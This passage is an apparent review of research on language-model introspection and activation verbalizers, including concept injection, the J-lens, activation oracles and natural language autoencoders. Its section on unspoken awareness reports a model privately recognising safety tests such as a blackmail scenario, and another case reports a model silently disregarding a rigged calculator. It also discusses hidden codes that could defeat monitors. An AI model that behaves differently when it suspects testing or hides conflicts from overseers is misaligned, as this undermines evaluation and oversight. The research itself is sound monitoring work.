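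To test this account, the researchers injected concepts but reset the 200 leading gates to their values from a run without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they supplied the "yes" and asked only for a name, the same edit lowered correct naming much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. This agrees with the separation between detection and naming that Lederman and Mahowald inferred from the models' answers.

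The researchers also tested whether each concept direction only pushes the answer towards "yes". If that were the full explanation, reversing an injected direction should push the answer towards "no". They formed pairs from easily detected concepts and took the difference between the two concepts in each pair. For 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both when they added this difference and when they subtracted it, which a push towards "yes" along one direction can't explain.

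Zou and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads in their own task. A group of 32 heads affected whether the model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it named. When the researchers took the 32 heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the second position.

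Preference training seems to produce the default "no". Before Gemma is trained to act as an assistant, it answers "yes" when asked if it detects an injection in about 40% of injection trials, but also in 42.3% of control trials, so its answers don't indicate whether there was an injection. In OLMo, another family of models, false alarms fell to about zero only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on good answers alone did not have this effect.

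Training may also make models deny states that they could report. Macar and colleagues removed a direction involved in refusing requests, and Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. This looks like a large gain in ability, but it may be mostly a lower threshold for saying yes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends borrowing from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate the two. Its usual measure of sensitivity is

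d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations above or below 50%. After the edit, d′ is 0.35 − (−1.45) = 1.8. Before it, the hit rate gives −1.24, and a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give −3.09, for a d′ of 1.85. The observed 0% is compatible with such a rate, so the edit may not have improved the model's sensitivity at all.

The effect of a second change is harder to explain this way. The researchers trained a single list of numbers to add to the model's activations on every run. On 100 new concepts, adding it raised detection by 75 points without causing false alarms. Either way, a model's failure to report an injection is poor evidence that its activations contain no trace of one.

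### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that experiments like these do not show introspection in a strong sense, which would have to meet two conditions.

The first is **privileged access**. A report must depend on the model's internal state in a way that the input alone does not reveal. However, a given model always computes the same activations from the same text, so an observer with a copy of the model could compute them too. Singh and colleagues discuss a stricter version by Song and colleagues, in which a model has privileged access if its reports are more reliable than any outside method that needs no more computation.

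The second condition is **second-order computation**. The report has to come from a representation that is about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Every layer of a network computes with the previous layer's activations, so it isn't enough for the report to depend on an internal state. A model that judges the sentiment of a film review uses its internal representation of sentiment, but nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the distinction to the one between an ordinary program, which uses values in memory, and a "reflective" program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

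Accurate reports alone can't establish the second condition. Suppose that injections make activation vectors longer, and that a simple rule inside the network produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever their length passes a threshold. The sentence would usually be true and would depend on the internal state, but the rule would be no more introspective than a thermostat, which also just compares a measurement with a threshold.

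Lindsey's own criteria are similar but looser. A report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes, without that dependence passing through the model's earlier output. It must also come from an internal representation of the state rather than a direct translation of the state into words. If stimulating a network makes it complete "I am thinking about" with "love", the last criterion isn't met. Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this criterion. The best of that evidence comes from the question about detection, since the "bread" direction has no obvious connection to the word "yes".

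### What a classifier can do with the input alone

Researchers can test the first condition by training a classifier on the input and checking whether it predicts the internal state as well as the model does. Singh and colleagues applied this test to experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models predicted labels drawn from their own activations. The inputs were short first-person statements about everyday conduct, some describing wrongdoing. Ji-An and colleagues measured the model's activation along some direction for each statement, sorted the results into "high" and "low", showed the model labeled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did so well above chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

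A model could easily report its activation along a direction that separates cruel statements from kind ones without monitoring its activations, because it would only have to distinguish the two kinds of statement. Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by shuffling the moral labels before they trained the probe that defined the direction. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. They also tested directions that came from the main patterns of variation in the activations. For these, a classifier trained only on the numbers that represent the tokens before the network processes them matched or beat the model.

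The first result is weaker evidence than the second. A direction fitted to random labels may be mostly noise, and a model could lack access to it and still have access to its more important states. The classifier's success shows a narrower point more firmly, that the original task could be solved without privileged access.

They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which gave models false information that conflicted with what the models had learned. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France might be given text that supports Rome. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly the activations favored each city, sorted the measurements into three classes, and asked the models to predict the class. The models were right 42–54% of the time. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and none of the conflicting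 text was right 50–57% of the time. The comparison was uneven because the classifier learned from hundreds of examples and the models from 30, but it still shows that much of the answer can be predicted from the names alone.

### An obsession that comes from the prompt

Concept injection passes the test of privileged access by design, since the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues instead asked what the model's reports track. In Lindsey's experiment, "something altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and wants to relate everything to it. This makes the model's state unusual without any injection.

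Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. When the only choices were "injected thought" and "nothing", they often classified the obsession as an injected thought. That might have been reasonable with no better option available, so the researchers added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed near chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed when given three choices.

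These models' reports therefore don't specifically track interventions on activations. It is less clear whether this counts against introspection. A person might know that a tune is stuck in their head without knowing whether they heard it on the radio. Singh and colleagues accept this point, writing that a genuine monitor could represent its states while "being oblivious to their provenance". They add that even a model that passed the three-way test would not have satisfied the second condition.

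The Claude models Lindsey tested had some ability to distinguish text from injected content. When Lindsey injected a word while the models processed an unrelated sentence, they could often name the word if asked for their thoughts and repeat the sentence exactly if asked for the text. But Lindsey didn't ask them where the word came from in this test, and the prompts specified which of the two to report.

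Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends internally on the change and isn't a direct translation of it into an answer. Only Singh and colleagues require a representation about a representation, so the two groups could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about what to call introspection.

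### Models trained to describe themselves

All of this concerns models not trained for the task. Training can produce much better reports, but it may do so by adding a new mechanism, so a trained model's success doesn't show what it could do before training.

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, such as a property of the answer it would give to a question. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model predicted itself more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behavior. This suggests privileged access, but Singh and colleagues point out that the model could succeed by working out internally what it would answer and reading the property off the result, which requires no representation of its own states. Song and colleagues found that models' stated judgments about grammar matched their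 own probabilities for sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Plunkett and colleagues trained models to have preferences of known strength. As Singh and colleagues describe the experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as one buying a condo and another buying a refrigerator. Each person weighed five attributes, with random weights between −100 and 100. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. For example, a hypothetical buyer with a weight of 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area would often choose a small condo with high ceilings, which common sense about buyers would not predict.

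In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table gives correlations.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and the weights behind the models' choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and the weights behind the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Guesses by a model without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |

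The last row rules out guessing from general knowledge. Training on accurate reports also improved the models' reports about preferences nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Still, the models might have stored a fact about themselves during training ("I value high ceilings") and retrieved it later, without monitoring any decision. In any case, the reports concern lasting preferences, so they don't show that a model can report what is active during a particular computation.

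A stored fact about a model's behavior should go out of date when that behavior changes. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to trained explanations in that case. In one task, the model Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: A". The researchers recorded its answers with and without the hint, then trained it to say how removing the hint would change its answer. The training also penalized changes in the model's behavior, but some occurred anyway.

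Suppose the original model chose A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model chooses B both times. An explanation of the original model's behavior would say that its answer changes to B without the hint, and an explanation of the trained model's behavior would say that its answer stays the same. On new questions where these explanations differed, the trained model's explanation favored its current behavior 79% of the time, although all the explanations it was trained on described the original model. The figure was 82% for moral judgments about personal stories and 63% for refusals of requests.

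Without the penalty on changes in behavior, the result reversed, and explanations fitted the original model better. Guo and colleagues think that training must keep explanations and current behavior similar enough for the model to connect them, though some of their experiments with learning rates suggest this account is incomplete. They also patched activations between questions and measured the effects on answers and on explanations. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty uses much of the same computation to answer and to explain.

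That is more useful than a stored fact because the explanation can remain accurate after further training. It doesn't require introspection in the strong sense, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that it does. Like Binder's model, this one may be working out what it would answer without the hint.

### The J-lens and what a model can report

A network can also use information that it can't report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the information that a network can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later.

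If somebody changes an activation *h* slightly at one layer, the final-layer activations at that token and later ones change too. The ratios between these changes form a table called a Jacobian. The J-lens averages it over 1,000 texts and over pairs of positions:

J = average of (∂h_final at the same or a later token / ∂h)

Averaging matters because one text may put an activation to an unusual use. What remains is the activation's general tendency to make the model write certain words. Ignoring a final rescaling, the score of a word is

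score = u · (J h)

where *u* is the list of weights with which the model turns its final activation into a score for that word. Suppose, in an invented case with two numbers, that J turns (1, 3) into (3, 2) by swapping the entries and doubling the one that moves to second place. A word with *u* = (1, 0) scores 3, and a word with *u* = (0, 1) scores 2. Combining *u* and J in advance gives each word its own direction, here (0, 1) and (2, 0), and the score is the usual weighted sum. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, which works well only in late layers.

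Gurnee and colleagues call these directions J-lens vectors. There are more of them than the activation has entries, so combinations of them could reproduce any activation. The J-space therefore includes only activations that are weighted sums of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of its variation.

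Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored high in the J-lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". They repeated the swap for 14 categories, such as animals and countries. They also ran the swap with concept directions made by Lindsey's recipe, which they split into a part inside the J-space and the remainder, scaled to the same size.

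| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item was among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| The part of the concept direction inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder of the concept direction | 5% |

The part inside the J-space typically contained only 6–7% of the concept direction's variation. The remainder's effect fell to zero when the researchers also stopped it from reintroducing the concept into the J-space in later layers.

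Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method builds in some connection with reporting, because they chose the J-lens vectors for their effect on words, so the 88% is unsurprising. The 5% is more informative, since the other 93% of a concept's representation could have affected the answer by another route.

The J-lens also helps explain wrong guesses. The researchers injected nothing but began the model's answer with a claim to have detected an injected thought. The word the model was then most likely to name was "elephant", which the J-lens had already shown while the model was processing the question. Injecting the vector for "lightning" at that point made the model name lightning instead. So a wrong name in an injection experiment may be an accurate report of something already active that the experimenter hadn't injected.

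A model can also use a distinction that doesn't appear in the J-lens. When a passage called for an adjective next, Sonnet 4.5 supplied one, but "adjective" was not among the top J-lens words. When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared among them at three points in the same passage. The question had changed what the J-space contained. Asking a model about its state may therefore create the state it reports, so researchers should compare the activations with those from a run without the question.

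Instructions had a similar effect. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared at the top of the J-lens in several layers. In a larger set of trials, a concept appeared most often when models were told to think about it, less often when they were told to ignore it, and least often when it wasn't mentioned.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in one theory of consciousness, a shared store whose contents many brain processes can use. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also see several close similarities. Gurnee and colleagues note that the brain's feedback loops have no clear counterpart in a transformer, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. A more pressing limit for identifying concepts is that the basic J-lens covers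 only those with a single-token name. It might cover "insult", for example, but not "polite remark that belittles its target".

### Reports as evidence

A report can be useful without being introspective in the strong sense. A thermometer represents nothing about itself, but people rely on it because its errors are known. On Lindsey's figures, a correct report from Opus 4.1 is useful in the same way. Opus 4.1 gives one in about 20% of trials with an injection, and false alarms occur in at most about 3% of trials without one, so a correct report favors an injection by at least 6 to 1. The absence of such a report is only weak evidence against an injection, because it occurs in about 80% of trials with an injection and nearly all trials without one.

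The strong sense matters when researchers want to trust reports about states they haven't tested. A rule that responds to the length of an activation would miss an injection that left the length unchanged, and would give a false alarm on an activation that was long for another reason. Singh and colleagues suggest testing both cases. They would also count it as evidence of monitoring if a signal generalized to other kinds of abnormal processing, or if the model used the signal for something besides the report, such as hedging an uncertain answer.

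Lindsey warns that it is unclear how results from injected concepts carry over to ordinary conditions, where activations come from the text alone. Naming the concept is the most important part of these reports for identification, but also the weakest, and "something is unusual" doesn't name anything. If the owner of the invented filter asks about a missed comment and the model answers "it sounded condescending", "condescension" is worth adding to the candidate descriptions. The owner can then choose comments that are condescending but not belittling, and train a probe to tell condescension from belittling.

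## Training a model to put activations into words

An activation verbalizer can describe the activations of another model (the target) in whole sentences, whereas the J-lens is limited to single-token names. In the invented example, the site's owner could give a verbalizer the filter's activation for a polite insult it missed and read the resulting description. It is hard to tell whether the description comes from the activation or is only a plausible guess.

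### From Patchscopes to LatentQA

The first methods of this kind needed no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, copy one token's activation into a second run of a language model, where the prompt asks a question about the activation or leaves a sentence to complete. If the activation came from a text about Paris, the model may complete "The name of the city is" with "Paris". Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues note in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026) that Patchscopes usually inserts the activation at each layer in turn and succeeds if any output contains the right answer. A model with 32 layers therefore gets 32 attempts.

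LatentQA, also from 2024, trained the second model. It gave the first model a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded that model's activations during a conversation. It then trained the second model, a decoder, to answer questions about the instruction from the activations.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to a wider range of tasks. Their oracles are copies of the target with a small set of added weights, trained to answer any question about an activation. The million or so training examples came from three sources:

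- LatentQA's questions about hidden instructions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- Seven classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive.
- Context prediction, in which the oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after them. This needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

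The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then a row of question marks, one for each activation, and then the question. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation *h* at each question mark changes to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where *v* is the target's activation and ‖v‖ is its length. For example, if *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle receives only the direction of *v*, so it can't report anything that the target encodes in an activation's length.

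Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on activations from the original model and then used it on fine-tuned copies. In one test, each copy had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle received the copy's activations from a conversation in which the word never appeared, and had to name the word.

### Natural language autoencoders

The user of an oracle has to think of a question, and part of the oracle's training requires known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. An NLA resembles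 a sparse autoencoder, but uses English text in place of the list of feature strengths.

Both models start as copies of the target. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description and applies a learned linear formula to its own activation at the last token. Training repeats four steps:

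1. Collect activations from a large body of text and scale each to length 1.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description *z* back into an activation, AR(*z*).
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖h − AR(z)‖², and adjust the verbalizer, by reinforcement learning, to make the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely.

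A description can give a low reconstruction error without being true or even readable. In early runs that began from plain copies of the target, the text sometimes became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore added a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at some token and listed what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. A penalty during later training keeps the verbalizer close to this starting point. The researchers acknowledge that the lists, which are Claude's guesses, introduce unknown biases.

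They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Suppose four activations are equally common: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and each is at a squared distance of 1 from it, so a reconstructor that always returns the mean has an FVE of 0. If another reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.4) for (1, 0), its squared error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. If its squared error is the same for the other three, its FVE is 1 − 0.20 / 1 = 0.80.

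The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8. FVE rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

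### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

If a description captures something the target uses, editing the description should change what the target does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times before the model had written the second line.

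The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

They then steered the model by adding a scaled Δ only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and other completions were strange ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat").

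The experiment supports only the edited part of the description, because anything that stays the same in both versions tends to cancel in the subtraction. This includes the heading "Foolish poetry!", which was not in the prompt. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so Δ may simply have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids this last problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the system prompt and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of steering in a random direction. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the behavior is fragile, and the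 researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Descriptions as leads

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still replied in Russian when the message said "champagne" instead. Across five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language and almost never other foreign languages.

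This suggested to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that the model kept guessing the user's native language, perhaps because of faulty training data. They searched the data and found examples where somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This finding strongly supports the descriptions because the training data is independent of the NLA.

In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. To check this, the researchers traced which SAE features influenced the answer and found a feature for "ends in 91" that was active while the model read the question. In both cases, the researchers got a hypothesis from the NLA and confirmed it with another method.

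### Three tests of unspoken awareness

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognizes them and behaves differently. In a version of the blackmail scenario from the section on interventions, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about suspecting a test. But the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can directly verify whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that belief and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed too. For each transcript, they took the descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's response and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of those descriptions.

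They first compared tests with real use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. In real coding sessions, the share was 2 in 50. They then steered the model with a direction for "this is a test". On all six evaluations in that experiment, adding the direction raised the share of aware transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The share fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within noise.

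The first and third tests change the text as well as any belief the model has about it, so a verbalizer that only recognized the style of a benchmark question would get similar results. Both of the flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations, which suggests that the topic alone can trigger the measure. In the steering test, the researchers put the concept into the activations, so the test shows that the NLA can report the concept when it is present, but not how often it is present without steering.

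The percentages also depend on the counting rule. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware. The rule can also miss cases: on the blackmail evaluation, it found less awareness than the model expressed openly, probably because 50 tokens rarely included the short passage where the model expressed that awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

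### Which claims to believe

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the target was processing. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text. One passage was about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty. The description was right about the subject but wrong that the passage named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular chronicle.

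In general, claims about themes were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details, and most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, even though true claims helped reconstruction more.

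In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three smaller open models and found that the rate of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. These figures are not simply error rates, because a claim about the target's plans can be true without any support in the text. But many of the errors are clear. For example, one source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

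The same descriptions were still useful. A judge that saw only the description picked the source passage's true continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. To do this, the judge may only need to know that the passage is about a performer's real name, whichever name the description gives.

Training can reduce the false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, although the NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also found that with longer training, reconstruction kept improving but descriptions became less informative about a text's historical period and the methods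 behind the target's mathematical answers.

### Why a wrong description can score well

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. A library's shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its plot.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which Zhang and Turner trained one NLA from an ordinary warm start and another from a warm start with implausible claims. Their final reconstruction scores (FVE) were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that the words mean what they appear to mean, and much of an NLA's plausibility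 comes from its warm start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on particular wording. But a code can also consist of false statements. Suppose the two models have learned to use a certain king's name as a signal that a text concerns the Joseon dynasty, even when the text doesn't mention him. The French translation would still name the king, and the reconstructor would still recover the right activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where the truth was known, pairs of verbalizers and reconstructors consistently came to rely on false statements under standard training.

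Squared error can also fail to reward a true statement. In the example with four activations, suppose a description of (1, 0) establishes only that the second entry is 0. This rules out two of the four possibilities, but the remaining two, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), still average (0, 0). The best guess is therefore the same as with no description, and the error doesn't fall. Lek and colleagues use a similar example to motivate Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise, so ruling out possibilities helps. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

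### Answers available from the text alone

A verbalizer might score well by reconstructing the target's input text and answering from that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this on six tasks from earlier studies, such as naming a country's currency. They compared a LatentQA decoder with a model of the same type given the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama, both averaged 64%. With Ministral, the decoder averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%. Success on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything about the target's processing.

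They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and gave only the reconstruction to a question-answering model, which did about as well as the decoder on most of the tasks. This shows that the decoder could answer by reconstructing the input text, though it doesn't prove that it does.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends tests that an oracle should be able to pass but that are hard for a model that reads only the text. It adds that an oracle no better than the text-only model would offer no advantage as a monitor, but could still help determine whether a particular activation contains a piece of information. The owner of the invented filter can run a simple version of this check by giving a language model the missed comment and the same question, without the activation. If the model also answers "condescension", the verbalizer's answer is weak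 evidence about the filter.

Bazzani and Mossing have better evidence that a verbalizer can add something. They gave Qwen3-8B English essays and asked for the writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the request. They then asked again, replacing each essay with an NLA's descriptions of several activations the essay had produced in Qwen. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. The same was true when it was asked for the age of bloggers and the period of old books. The text contained the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 inferred all three from it much more accurately, but the descriptions brought out something that Qwen had computed and didn't report when asked.

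It is much less certain whether a verbalizer can reveal why a model gave an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood put pressure on two models, for instance by adding a stated preference to a survey question, and examined NLA descriptions of the resulting activations. A simple classifier could predict from a description's words which answer the model would give (AUROC of at least 0.98) and, where this was measurable, which answer the pressure favored (at least 0.81). On the same questions, it could barely predict whether the pressure had changed the answer (at most 0.60, where 0.5 is chance).

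Bazzani and Mossing, whose NLAs also improved little on a similar task, suspect that activations carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Sood's results suggest instead, at least for those two models, that the descriptions leave out information the activations contain, because linear probes on the same activations did better than the descriptions by 0.06 to 0.28. Adding a true sentence about the pressure to a description helped the reconstructor no more than adding a false one, so training didn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning the pressure.

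### Whose knowledge the description reflects

Verbalizers are language models, so they may answer from their own knowledge instead of the target's. To separate the two, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people, gave each one six attributes, such as a country and a favorite food, and fine-tuned a target model on their biographies. They then gave the target only a person's name, and a LatentQA decoder that had never encountered these people answered questions about that person from the target's activations.

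The decoder gave the right country 72% of the time when the attributes fitted the names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the shuffled case, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so it was guessing from the names. With made-up countries and foods, its accuracy was zero.

In the opposite experiment, the researchers taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The verbalizer then answered 12–45% of the questions correctly. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but all must have come from the verbalizer.

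Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles more broadly and did somewhat better on shuffled biographies. Their oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These oracles do recover some of the target's private knowledge. Their scores may be low partly because a model that has read only "My name is Maria Silva" has little need to compute her favorite food.

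### Confidence, wording and blind spots

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess without indicating doubt. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a usable measure of confidence. They ran four oracles on the secret-word task, with 20 possible words and 6,000 samples for each method. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

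| Source of the confidence | Correct answers, range over four oracles | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The written number is useless, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement among repeated answers is much more informative, just as repeated claims in NLA descriptions are more reliable. Scoring a list of candidates works best. It also produces more correct answers, because in free text the oracles often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password". But the list must contain the right answer, and someone looking for an unknown concept doesn't have such a list.

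An oracle's answers also depend on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered scores by about 10%. An oracle can also make up an answer from details in the question. An NLA isn't given a question, so when it mentions Russian, this is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

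Training an oracle on a model's own activations can make it worse at reading that model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports this result for five secret words. For models that gave hints freely, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word. For models trained to refuse questions about the secret, the differences were smaller, but training on the same word still brought no reliable advantage.

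The oracles that failed still contained the information, as a probe on their activations identified the word far more often than chance. Removing the extra training from the oracle's middle layers, especially 18 to 23, partly restored the answer. The word may have left a similar trace in every training example, so that the oracle learned to ignore it as background. Whatever the cause, an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent, particularly if the oracle was trained on the model under investigation.

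### Do models explain themselves best?

If models have privileged access to their own workings, a model trained to explain itself should do better than another model given the same training to explain it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. They trained several models to label the target's SAE features and tested them on new features and on whole activations. The score for new features measures how well a label matches the existing one. The score for whole activations measures how well a label predicts where in a text the target's activations point in the same direction.

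| Model trained as explainer | New SAE features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (its chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |

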